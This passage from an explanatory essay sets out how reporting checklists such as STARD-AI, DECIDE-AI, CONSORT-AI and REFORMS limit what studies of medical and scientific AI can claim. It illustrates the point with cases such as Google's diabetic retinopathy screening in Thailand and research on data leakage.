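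The finished list, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, has 40 numbered items. Counting lettered subitems separately, it adds 14 items and rewords four older ones. Five of the new items concern ethics, commercial interests, access to data and code, and whether the system's outputs are stored for audit. The other nine, which cover the data, the test and its users, do the most to limit a claim.

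**Intended use and workflow.** Authors already had to describe the test's intended use in the introduction. The reworded item 3 adds its "integration into an existing or new workflow", and the new item 15d covers the intended user and the expertise they need. Whether a test is accurate enough depends on its role. Nurses might use the eye model for triage, to decide who should see a specialist. The main danger then is missing a patient, so sensitivity has to be very high. A specialist using it to confirm a diagnosis before treatment would instead need very high specificity.

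**Origin and division of the data.** Under STARD-AI, authors state whether the data came from routine care, were collected for the study or came from an open-source repository (item 11). They also state who labelled the data and what experience those people had (item 12). They describe how they developed the test and give the sample sizes for training, validation, testing and external evaluation (item 15b). If they tested it on an independent dataset, they assess how that dataset differs from the others (item 29). Eligibility criteria now cover data as well as people (item 7), so readers can see whether a team excluded blurred photographs, for example.

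Measured accuracy can depend on where the test data came from. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled sensitivity of 94% in studies that used internal test data and 85% in those that used external data. Specificity was almost the same. The confidence intervals overlap slightly and the two groups of studies tested different systems, so the data's origin may not explain the whole gap. Another meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting gastrointestinal luminal pathologies*, found similar performance on internal and external data, although only five of its studies used internal data.

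**Equipment and version.** Item 13 covers the make and model of the devices that captured the data, and the "software (with version number) used to engineer the index test". This goes further than TRIPOD+AI, but read literally it covers the version of the software used to build the test, not the version of the test itself. Sometimes researchers cannot find out which version of a test they used. De Luca and colleagues used ChatGPT through its website, which did not show the exact version of GPT-4o, and they warn that later versions may give different results.

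Under item 28, authors report whether their datasets have the distribution of the condition "that one would expect from the intended use population". This is the most direct response to the prevalence problem. Authors can comply by answering "no", which would warn readers not to rely on the predictive values.

Under item 15c, which is unchanged from 2015, authors define and justify the test's threshold and state whether they chose it before seeing the results. Cohen and colleagues explain that a team that tries many thresholds and reports the best one will probably overestimate the test's accuracy, especially in a small study. Their example of a justified threshold comes from researchers who evaluated a stool test for bowel disease at 50 nanograms per millilitre because the Dutch screening programme was expected to use that value, so the result applied to a decision the programme was likely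 to make.

**Subgroups.** Authors report "any analyses of variability" in accuracy (item 21), such as differences between hospitals or patient groups, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. A new item covers analysis of the system's errors, and assessments of algorithmic bias and fairness, "if undertaken" (item 23). A team that did none of these analyses has nothing to report, as with variation between hospitals in TRIPOD+AI.

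Differences in accuracy between patient groups can change what a test result means. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe an exercise test for heart disease whose positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. For a patient with a 20% chance of heart disease before the test, a positive result would raise that chance to about 81% in the first group and 49% in the second.

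In the discussion section, authors address the study's limitations, including generalisability (item 33), and its "implications for practice, including the intended use and clinical role" of the test (item 34). Both items come from STARD 2015, whose developers added them to stop authors from "jumping to unwarranted conclusions". Cohen and colleagues want authors to estimate the direction and likely size of any bias, and to discuss whether the test is accurate enough for its purpose. They quote a study whose conclusion states the test's user, setting, role and error rate: primary care doctors could use a clinical score combined with a blood test to rule out pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, in four or five of every ten patients, with a failure rate below 2%.

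### How the reference standard limits the claim

Accuracy figures are calculated as if the reference standard were always right. Researchers who score a model against radiologists' readings are measuring how well it reproduces those readings. If the radiologists miss a tumour, a model that finds it will be marked wrong and a model that also misses it will be marked right. With biopsies as the reference standard, the researchers could tell which model was correct.

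The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advises companies not to use the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" when they compare a test with something other than a reference standard. Its non-binding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends calling the results "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead, although the arithmetic is the same. The FDA's reason is that "two tests could agree and both be wrong".

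It is not always obvious which methods qualify as a reference standard, and the FDA leaves this to opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators. Where no standard exists, the FDA accepts that a panel of experts may construct one, provided they do so independently of the new test's results. The panel of eye specialists in the invented study might qualify, but a single radiologist's routine report probably would not if a biopsy were available.

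The wording of a claim should change with the standard:

| What the researchers compared the model with | What they can claim |
|---|---|
| One radiologist's report | The model agreed with the radiologist on this share of scans |
| A panel of specialists using set criteria | The model found this share of the cases that met the panel's criteria |
| Biopsy | The model found this share of confirmed tumours among patients who had a biopsy |
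| A year of follow-up | The model found this share of the cancers that came to light within a year |

A biopsy gives the most secure diagnosis in this table, but doctors do not take tissue from everyone, so a study of biopsied patients leaves out those whose growths looked harmless. All 90 growths in De Luca and colleagues' study had a histopathological diagnosis, so the results may not apply to growths that a doctor would only have watched. Some researchers address this by using biopsy for patients with a suspicious scan and follow-up for the rest. Cohen and colleagues consider this a possible source of bias and want authors to specify which patients had which reference standard.

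De Luca and colleagues handled the distinction well by reporting accuracy against histopathology separately from agreement with three eye specialists. The agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The same specialists had written the notes that the model read, which may have raised the agreement.

It is hard to say how much the choice of standard usually changes the result. In the gastrointestinal meta-analysis, pooled sensitivity was 90.5% in studies that used expert opinion and 79.8% in those that used histopathology. Models that copy experts' mistakes would produce such a gap, but the confidence interval for the histopathology figure runs from 38% to 96%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. *Hidden Signals in Serum Protein Electrophoresis*, a review of AI that reads a blood protein test, makes the safer point that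 agreement with experts and comparison with a confirmatory laboratory test measure different things, so the figures are not interchangeable.

In some studies, the AI test helps set the standard it is judged by. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* evaluates software that detects pulmonary embolism on scans. If the software and the original radiology report agreed, the researchers accepted the shared answer as correct. They reviewed only the disagreements, and the reviewers could see the software's output. If the software and the report both missed an embolism, the result therefore counted as a correct negative, which would make both look more sensitive than they were. The FDA's definition of a reference standard excludes this approach, because the standard must not take account of the new test's result. The FDA describes a better option for researchers who can't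 check every scan. They can apply the reference standard to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjust the estimates statistically.

To make problems with the reference standard visible, STARD-AI says that authors should describe the standard in enough detail for others to repeat it (item 16a), explain why they chose it if there were alternatives (item 16b), and report whether the people applying it knew the AI's result (item 17b). *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* found that only five of 186 studies of AI for cancer imaging explained their choice of reference standard, although half had used a definitive one such as histopathology.

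### What authors still decide

STARD-AI sets no minimum accuracy, so authors judge whether a test is good enough for its role. They can make that judgement more credible by stating a target in advance under item 4, which covers objectives and hypotheses. One study in Cohen and colleagues' document tested whether strategies for diagnosing throat infections exceeded 95% sensitivity. Without a target, almost any result can be described as promising. Cohen and colleagues cite a check of 126 accuracy studies published in leading journals in 2010, which found that 88% stated no clear hypothesis.

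Researchers also choose how to count results that are neither positive nor negative, and the checklist only requires them to report their choice (item 19). Suppose that, of 100 patients with a disease, 80 test positive, 10 test negative and 10 have an unclear result. Sensitivity is 89% if the researchers drop the unclear results, 80% if they count them as misses and 90% if they count them as correct.

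The same is true of blinding, which means keeping information from the people who read a test. Cohen and colleagues write that the point of the item is "not that blinding is desirable or undesirable". A radiologist who knows a patient's symptoms may read a scan differently, but radiologists may also know the symptoms when the hospital uses the test, so whether to blind them depends on the claim.

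Authors may want more help with these decisions than the checklist gives. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists length and a lack of detailed instructions for authors among STARD-AI's limitations.

To judge whether the choices were sound, readers need a separate tool, as they do for prediction models. For accuracy studies, that tool is QUADAS, now in its third version. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that QUADAS-3 applies to individual estimates, so a paper that covers more than one condition or setting may need several assessments. For example, a paper's estimate for a specialist hospital may be sound even if its estimate for primary care is badly biased.

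## AI in clinical use: early studies and randomised trials (DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI)

An accuracy study ends when the test returns a result. In a clinic, someone then has to see the result, believe it and act on it before the patient benefits. The invented model for eye photographs picked out 90 of every 100 patients with the disease, and the clinics' usual screening picked out 80. Suppose nurses doubt some of the model's alarms and refer only 75 of the 90 patients, and 60 of those see a specialist. If 65 of the 80 patients from the usual screening see a specialist, the model has helped fewer people despite being more accurate.

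Users also affect a system's accuracy through what they enter. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab. When volunteers used them, the results were worse than with a Google search because of how the volunteers worded their prompts.

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, treat the users and the workplace as part of what a study tests. Under both their DECIDE-AI checklist and CONSORT-AI, authors who say that a system helps patients must also describe who used it, where and how.

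### Unreadable images and Google's screening system in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy can blind people with diabetes if doctors do not catch it early. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the answer could take ten weeks. Google's deep learning system could identify signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

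Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses using Google's deep learning system at 11 Thai clinics, on regular visits over eight months. Google had designed the system to reject photographs below a certain quality to protect its accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they could see no sign of disease in the picture, and they sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit it.

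The system also had to upload each image for processing. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours because the internet was slow. But the system also let nurses identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner.

Excluding unreadable images can change an accuracy figure substantially. Suppose a clinic screens 100 people who have the disease, along with others who don't. The images of 20 of them are unreadable, and the model flags 72 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 72 ÷ 80 = 90% on readable images and 72 ÷ 100 = 72% on all patients with the disease. Both calculations are correct. A camera engineer might want the first figure, but a patient who has not yet been photographed needs the second because their image may turn out to be unreadable.

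A manager cannot work out from either figure how many patients will reach a specialist, because that depends on what the clinic does about unreadable images. Suppose a fifth of the images from the 900 patients without the disease are also unreadable, and the model wrongly flags 5% of the remaining 720.

| Clinic's policy on unreadable images | Referrals among the 100 with the disease | Referrals among the 900 without it |
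|---|---|---|
| Send the patient home | 72 | 36 |
| Refer every such patient | 92 | 216 |

The Thai clinics started with the second policy, which in the example catches 20 more cases but sends 180 more people to a specialist they don't need. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team then changed the study's protocol so that eye specialists reviewed unreadable images alongside the patient's medical records, which spared some patients an unnecessary journey. The clinics could make this change without altering the software or its accuracy on readable images.

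The share of unreadable images varies with the setting and with who takes them. MDedge, a medical news site, reported on a US study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer.

Researchers can report the share of patients whose images the system could read. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which led the FDA to authorise a retinal screening system, gives that share as 96.1% and the sensitivity among those patients as 87.2%. If patients with the disease were as easy to photograph as the rest, the system detected about 84% of all cases. The operators had standardised training before the study, so a clinic with untrained staff might get fewer readable images.

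More recent studies vary in which images they analyse. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* reports one analysis under current screening conditions and another without poor-quality images, so readers can see what better photographs would achieve. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* reports a sensitivity of about 90% for deciding whom to refer, after the researchers excluded 21.1% of the images. These figures are very close to the invented ones, although the 21.1% includes images excluded for reasons other than being unreadable.

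The Thai fieldwork is now old and is little evidence of how well Google's system works today. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a larger study, of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%. Overall, 31.5% of patients received a referral, a figure that includes referrals for unreadable images. Retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so the study is weaker evidence about clinics that would use the software without a specialist. Google says its model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings.

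### DECIDE-AI: the first small studies in live care

DECIDE-AI has 17 AI-specific items, divided into 28 subitems, and ten generic items that would suit most kinds of study. It covers systems that support human decisions and excludes those that act alone, because Vasey and colleagues expected AI to assist clinicians rather than replace them for the foreseeable future.

Under DECIDE-AI, authors first describe the system's intended use. Item 2a covers the medical problem, current practice and the intended patients. Item 2b covers the intended users, the system's planned place in a patient's care and its intended effect. The later items cover what happened when people tried to use the system that way.

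The experts who developed the checklist debated at length whether users count as study participants. They decided to count them, since a doctor's experience can change how well a system works. Authors therefore report how they recruited users and by what criteria (item 3b), what training the users had (item 3c) and what their characteristics were (item 9b). These details can considerably limit what a study can claim. If six doctors volunteered because they like new technology, and the company's engineers trained them for two days, the study is weak evidence of how well the system would work in a hospital that gives all its doctors a short training video.

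Authors describe the setting in which the system was implemented (item 5a). They also describe the workflow, when people used the system, and who made the final decision (item 5b). In the results, they report how often people used the system and whether they used it as intended (item 10a), and how it changed the workflow (item 10b). The extra specialist visits in Thailand would belong under item 10b. Authors also report how much input data was missing (item 9a), which would cover the rejected photographs.

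Item 12 covers agreement between users and the system, including any departures from its recommendations and the reasons for them. The reasons matter because users who behave very differently can have the same rate of agreement. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 85 are right, and two doctors each follow 85 of them. The first doctor rejects exactly the 15 wrong ones and makes 100 correct decisions, 15 more than the system alone. The second follows all 15 wrong ones, rejects 15 right ones and makes 70 correct decisions, 15 fewer than the system alone.

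Under DECIDE-AI, authors report how they defined and identified significant errors (item 6a) and how they looked for risks to patients (item 6b). They then list the errors, with how often they occurred, their apparent causes and whether anyone could correct them (item 13a), and report any harm, including indirect harm (item 13b). An error may come from the recommendation, from the software or hardware around it, or from the user. A purchaser would want to know which, because more user training might solve user errors but would do little about errors in the recommendations.

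Human factors is the study of how people interact with equipment and procedures. Under DECIDE-AI, authors report how they studied human factors (item 7), how usable the system was (item 14a) and how users' performance changed with practice (item 14b). Some experts argued that researchers should do this work before a system reaches the clinic and report it separately. The DECIDE-AI group kept the items because tests outside the clinic do not reliably reveal every problem that arises inside it. Lighting and internet connections were two such problems at the clinics in Thailand.

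The DECIDE-AI checklist does not include user trust. Users learn from experience how far to rely on a system, and this changes its effect on their decisions, so a result from the first month may not hold a year later. Vasey and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left trust out because researchers have no accepted way to measure it. They left out interpretability (how well users can understand why a system produced an output) partly for the same reason. They note that consensus methods tend to produce conservative guidelines, since only widely accepted ideas get enough votes.

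Some experts also complained that the checklist requires more than fits in one paper. Vasey and colleagues reply that authors need not have studied everything on it. A team that did not measure learning curves can satisfy item 14b by saying so and explaining why. This is stricter than TRIPOD+AI's rule on variation between hospitals, which papers must report only "if examined".

### Why the small study comes before the trial

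A randomised trial needs a fixed intervention. If the developers change the software partway through, the result is an average over two versions and may not apply to the one a hospital buys. Vasey and colleagues note that some researchers would not allow such changes in a comparative trial, and that others accept them only if the protocol provides for them.

Early studies are often run to improve the system. The team may find that doctors overlook an alert, move it to another part of the screen and see whether that helps. Authors then report each change to the system or its hardware, when and why they made it, and how outcomes differed afterwards (item 11). The team can then use the improved version in the trial.

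An early study can also reveal dangerous faults while few patients are exposed to them. Vasey and colleagues compare such a study to the first two phases of drug testing, which come before a large trial of whether the drug works.

An early study can seldom show that a system improves care. Most have too few patients and users for a statistically reliable comparison, so DECIDE-AI treats a comparison group as optional. Without one, if 40 patients do well after their doctors use a system, they might have done equally well had the doctors not used it. The study can still support a claim that these doctors could use the system, followed its advice in most cases and encountered certain errors.

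DECIDE-AI's item on the conclusion is more specific than those in the other clinical checklists. Authors discuss "whether the results obtained support the intended use" in clinical settings (item 15). They have already named the patients, users and place in care under item 2, so a reader can compare the two passages. The item works best when the stated use is narrow, because almost any result could support a use as broad as "supporting clinicians".

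### CONSORT-AI: what exactly the trial tested

Randomisation makes the groups in a trial similar on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in their health to the AI system together with the way staff used it. Another hospital can expect a similar benefit only if it knows what the system was and how staff used it. Most of the 14 items that Liu and colleagues added to CONSORT 2010 cover these details. Journal editors told them that the details were often missing from the trial reports they received.

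CONSORT-AI requires the title or abstract to state that the intervention involves AI, the type of model and the intervention's intended use in the trial (items 1a,b). The introduction must explain the intervention's purpose, its users and its place in a patient's care (item 2a). The same algorithm could replace a doctor's reading of a scan, assist it or settle disagreements between two doctors, and a trial of one of these uses does not establish the benefit of another.

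CONSORT-AI separates eligibility criteria for patients (item 4a i) from those for input data (item 4a ii). A patient may qualify for a trial but have a scan too poor for the software to read. Authors must state any minimum standard for the data and say who checked whether the data met it, when and how.

The timing of that check affects what the trial can claim. If researchers photograph patients before randomisation and enrol only those with readable images, the comparison is fair but applies only to such patients. In the example above, a fifth of the people at the clinic would never have entered the trial. If researchers take the photographs after randomisation, removing patients with unreadable images makes the groups less comparable, unless they remove the same kind of patient from both. The AI-trial version of the CONSORT flow diagram, which tracks how many patients remain at each stage,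 shows these exclusions separately so that readers can count the missing patients.

Under item 4b, authors explain how they fitted the system into each site, including any special devices, computing hardware or cloud connection, and any changes to the algorithm, such as further training on local data. A hospital with slow internet might then decide that it could not reproduce the result. If every site in a trial tuned the software first, as four US health systems did with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the trial provides little evidence about the untuned product.

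The six parts of CONSORT-AI's item 5 describe the intervention. Under item 5 i, authors should state which version of the algorithm they used, whether it was the version in the earlier studies that justified the trial, and whether it changed during the trial. TRIPOD+AI has no such item. DECIDE-AI also covers the version, and it defines an AI system as the algorithm plus its software and hardware platforms, so a new server or screen could count as a new version even if the algorithm stayed the same.

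Authors also describe how staff acquired and selected the input data (item 5 ii) and how they handled poor or missing data, including what happened to the patient (item 5 iii). The researchers in Thailand would have reported their change of policy here. Liu and colleagues want the same information about the comparison group where relevant, since a radiologist may also be unable to read a blurred scan.

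A system's input sometimes depends on a person's skill. An endoscopist may choose which video clips the system will search for polyps, or a pathologist may mark the part of a slide it should examine. Item 5 iv covers this involvement and the expertise it requires. If the trial's endoscopists were unusually good at choosing clips, the system may find fewer polyps elsewhere.

Authors then specify the output (item 5 v), which might be a diagnosis, a probability, an alarm or an automatic action such as adjusting a drug infusion. They also explain how the output affected decisions (item 5 vi). Liu and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the probability of skin cancer. Authors should state how doctors used the estimate, such as by removing any growth with a probability above 80%. A hospital that used a 50% threshold would remove more growths, and its patients could have quite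 different outcomes with the same software.

Authors must also report where decisions departed from the plan. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, by Cruz Rivera and colleagues, describes SPIRIT-AI, a companion checklist for the protocol, the document that sets out a trial before it starts. If the protocol called for a doctor to review every alarm and the report shows that doctors reviewed half, the trial tested something other than what the researchers intended.

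Item 19 requires the results of any analysis of the system's errors, or an explanation of why none was done. Liu and colleagues were concerned that AI can fail in ways people do not anticipate. Invisible changes to a scan can reverse a diagnosis, and the same fault could affect every hospital that installs the software. Liu and colleagues also encourage, but do not require, authors to compare error rates between groups of patients.

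Finally, authors state whether and how others can obtain the system or its code, and under what restrictions (item 25). Without access, other researchers cannot test the same version on different patients, so the claim stays limited to the trial's own sites for longer.

The CONSORT-AI group discussed systems that keep learning from new data after installation but left them out because healthcare had no tangible examples in 2020. Such systems would be hard to fit into this framework, since the version patients encounter later might never have been tested in a trial. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers identify every change by version number and monitor the system after release.

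### From the methods to the conclusion

None of the 14 items covers the discussion section. Liu and colleagues considered the existing CONSORT 2010 discussion items sufficient for AI. These require authors to discuss the generalisability of the findings (item 21) and to give an interpretation "consistent with results" that balances benefits and harms and considers other evidence (item 22).

CONSORT-AI left unchanged the CONSORT item that calls for an interpretation consistent with the results. This was defensible, since the principle is the same for a drug and for software. But a paper can still name version 2.1, nurses with a day's training and a threshold of 80% in its methods, then conclude that "AI improves the detection of skin cancer". Reviewers have to judge whether that conclusion is consistent with the results. It would have been easier for them to check whether the conclusion repeated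 the version, users and setting, had an item required this.

CONSORT itself has since changed. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, replaced the 2010 list with one of 30 items and wrote that researchers should no longer use the old one. They plan to work with the developers of the various extensions to align them with the new list, and recommend the existing versions in the meantime. CONSORT-AI is not among the extensions they give as examples, but the advice seems to apply to it as well. No aligned version appears to have come out by December 2026, so authors have to combine a 2020 extension with a 2025 checklist whose items have different numbers. A comparison of the two lists in the supplement to the *CONSORT 2025 statement* makes it possible to match them:

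| Subject of the CONSORT-AI item | CONSORT 2010 item it belongs to | Nearest CONSORT 2025 item |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI and intended use, in the title or abstract | 1a, 1b | 1a, 1b |
| Intended use and users, in the introduction | 2a | 6 |
| Eligibility of patients and input data | 4a | 12a |
| Integration into the site | 4b | 11 |
| Version, inputs, expertise, outputs | 5 | 13 and 24a |
| Errors | 19 | 27 |
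| Access to the system | 25 | 5a, though item 4 on sharing data and code is closer in subject |

Two additions in the 2025 list help with reporting AI trials. Authors now give the eligibility criteria, where applicable, for sites and for the people who deliver the intervention (item 12b). Hopewell and colleagues had surgeons and physiotherapists in mind, but a nurse who operates a screening system could reasonably count. Authors also report how staff delivered the intervention and whether they did so as intended (item 24a). Any trial report must therefore cover some of what CONSORT-AI requires about users, even if its authors don't know about the extension.

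Generalisability, however, no longer has its own item. It is now one word in item 30, on limitations, between imprecision and multiple analyses. Authors still have to address it, and the limits of a finding arguably belong with its other limitations. But an author could more easily cover it in half a sentence, and reviewers no longer have a separate checklist box for it. The requirement for an interpretation consistent with the results remains unchanged as item 29.

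The guidance on abstracts is somewhat better than TRIPOD+AI's. The expanded 2025 checklist lists the eligibility criteria, settings, intervention, comparator and main result with its precision, so readers can learn a good deal about whom the trial tested from the abstract alone. For the conclusion, it lists only a "general interpretation of the results".

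## Scientific claims in any field: the REFORMS checklist

The four medical checklists cover systems that someone might use on patients. REFORMS is for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, even if nobody will ever use the model itself. For example, a political scientist might take a model's accuracy in predicting civil wars as evidence that such wars are predictable.

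Kapoor and colleagues use the term "machine-learning-based science" for research that uses machine learning to make scientific claims. A study's claim usually concerns a wide group of people or events, but its performance figure comes from one dataset. Researchers who use the REFORMS checklist write down their argument for why the figure supports the claim.

### Thirty-two items and 19 authors

The eight modules follow the course of a study. Researchers state their goals (three items), share what others need to reproduce the results (five), and describe the data (seven), its preparation (three) and the models (six). They then explain why no information about the right answers leaked into the model (three), report its performance and the uncertainty around it (three), and discuss how widely the findings apply (two).

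*REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, asks authors to give the page or section that covers each item, or to justify leaving it blank. It does not insist on strict adherence, and suggests that authors and referees decide which items are relevant. The preprint's title described REFORMS as "reporting standards", but Kapoor and colleagues changed this to "recommendations" for the 2024 journal version.

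The 19 REFORMS authors came together after a workshop on what its organisers called a reproducibility crisis in research that uses machine learning. Most of them had organised the workshop or spoken at it. They based the draft items on the stages of a typical machine learning project and on three older checklists, including TRIPOD 2015. They then discussed the draft at an online meeting and edited it together, removing items that would apply to few studies and flagging unclear wording.

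A Delphi survey would have brought in opinions from a wider group. *Machine Learning Applications in Population and Public Health* describes a small version of this, in which a panel rated draft recommendations at three online workshops and the guideline's developers then sent out a revised draft for further comment. Kapoor and colleagues report no scores, so readers can't see which items divided the group. Readers of CONSORT-AI can see that the item on poor-quality input data failed its first vote. The lack of outside scrutiny matters little for an item such as naming the population, since a claim about people has to be about some group. It matters more for demanding items, such as a script that reproduces every result, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge is a high standard.

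### From the claim to the data and back

The template gives "people engaging in online debates on climate change" as one example of a population. Suppose a team wants to know whether how these people write reveals who is open to persuasion. They train a model on posts from one English-language forum, where users can mark a reply as having changed their mind. For 80% of users, the model correctly predicts whether they will ever mark a reply this way.

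The team first names the population that the claim is about (item 1a) and explains why they chose it (item 1b). Researchers often leave this vague. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of a leading sociology journal that found none of its quantitative papers from 2018 had described what they were estimating in enough detail. Researchers may choose a population simply because they have data on it, but the data then limit the claim. If the forum team chose their population this way, their claim would be about the forum's users.

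Next, they describe the sampling frame and how they drew the sample from it (item 3b). Here the frame is everyone who posted on the forum in a given year. Under item 3g, they justify treating these users as representative of people who debate climate change online. They could compare the users' ages and nationalities with survey data, or weight the sample to match. If they know the sample is unrepresentative, they should say so under item 8a.

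Adding more users would not solve this problem. If forum users are unusually open to persuasion, sampling ten times as many of them gives a narrower confidence interval around the wrong figure. Unrepresentative data can still support comparisons within the sample, such as whether new users change their minds more often than long-time ones.

Item 4a covers exclusions. If the team drops everyone with fewer than 50 posts because the model needs plenty of text, the result applies only to frequent posters. Kapoor and colleagues cite research on how far social media posts spread, in which the apparent predictability of a post's success depended heavily on the popularity cutoff for including posts.

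The outcome can also narrow a claim. Researchers often want to study a construct, something they cannot observe directly, such as academic performance, so they measure a stand-in, such as grade point average. Item 3d requires a definition of the outcome variable, and Kapoor and colleagues want authors to note where it may differ from the construct. Some forum users may mark a reply out of politeness, and others may change their minds without telling anyone. The 80% is therefore the model's accuracy at predicting marks, and the team needs a further argument to support a claim about persuasion. Epic's sepsis model had a similar gap between billing records and the illness.

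Authors then present evidence that the finding applies beyond the sample, known as external validity (item 8a). They can test it on other data or argue from earlier research that other contexts are similar. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish claims about a pattern in the world, a particular trained model and a method of training models, because each needs different evidence. For example, researchers developed a method for assigning refugees to places where they were likely to find work. In tests on past records, it raised employment by roughly 40% to 70% on average. The researchers claimed that governments could use the method, not that the model they had trained was ready for use. A fair test of their claim would therefore allow retraining on local data, which a test of the trained model itself would not.

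### Saying where a finding should not hold

Item 8b is "Contexts in which the authors do not expect the study's findings to hold", which is more than a typical limitations paragraph provides. The forum team could write that their data came from a single forum, "which may limit generalisability". Almost any study could include such a sentence, and it doesn't tell a reader whether the result applies to newspaper comments or to people who rarely post.

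Under item 8b, the team might write that they do not expect the result to hold in private messages, where people write differently, or for people with fewer than 50 posts. Other researchers can test this, and a reviewer could reasonably object if the abstract recommended the model for "online conversations". The discussion items in the medical checklists require authors to address limitations or generalisability, but not to name a context in which they expect the result to fail.

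Kapoor and colleagues include the item because authors can best identify the limits of their own claims, and because failures of deployed models stem partly from inattention to where the models will not work. They also draw on a proposal by psychologists that every paper include a "constraints on generality" statement, partly to help others replicate the study.

Authors can satisfy the item by naming a context that nobody would have considered, such as debates in ancient Rome. They may also not know where their finding fails, since they have usually tested it in only one or two settings.

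### Leakage

A claim can also fail within its stated scope. Suppose the forum data included posts in which users thanked someone for changing their mind. The model could reach 80% accuracy just by recognising thanks, and it would then be far less accurate for people who had not yet made up their minds, even on the same forum.

Data leakage is a spurious relationship between the predictors and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a widely reported paper in which a model seemed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy because the researchers had tested it on data that were the same as, or similar to, its training data.

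REFORMS has three items on leakage. Authors justify that they prepared the data and built the model without using the test data (6a), explain how they dealt with duplicates and related cases, such as several scans from one patient (6b), and justify that each predictor is legitimate (6c). One predictor in Epic's original sepsis model was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors usually prescribe them once they suspect sepsis, so the predictor partly revealed the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

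*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews that had found leakage, covering 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan regard these counts as a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews examined only the papers' text and not their code.

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four contained leakage, the same four that had claimed a clear advantage for complex models. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in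 three papers. In the fourth, the difference in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage also includes testing on cases that do not represent the population in the claim. They cite a study of autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. They treat applying a sound result to a different population as a separate problem. Whether a test counts as leaky can thus depend on the claim. If a team tests a pneumonia model only on X-rays from its own hospital, the test is biased if they claim that the model works in hospitals generally, but may be sound if they claim only that it works at theirs. Readers and reviewers can't tell which applies unless the authors have named the population under item 1a.

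### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, asked how well researchers could predict what would happen to a group of American children and their families, using a study that had followed the children from birth. They gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected up to the time the child was nine, and six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The outcomes were the child's grade point average and grit, and whether the household had experienced eviction, material hardship, a caregiver's layoff or a caregiver's job training. Nobody could see the teams' scores on the final test data until the competition closed, which is a strong protection against leakage.

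The measure of success was:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from predicting the training average for everyone)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average for every family has an R² of 0. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grade point average, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.05 means the squared errors were only 5% smaller than those from predicting the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best submissions.

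The table below applies the REFORMS chain to this result. Some details of the sample come from *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same families.

| Step | Fragile Families Challenge |
|---|---|
| Population of the claim (1a) | The opening question is about life trajectories in general, but the conclusion is about "some settings" |
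| Sampling frame (3b) | Births in large US cities between 1998 and 2000, with extra births to unmarried mothers |
| Representativeness (3g) | A probability sample of those births, but rural children and later generations had no chance of selection |
| Exclusions (4a) | Two of 20 cities, where pilot versions of some questions differed, leaving 4,242 of 4,898 families |
| Outcome (3d) | Self-reports, so "grade point average" is what the family reported |
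| External validity (8a) | Predictability is likely to vary with the outcome, time gap, data source and social group |
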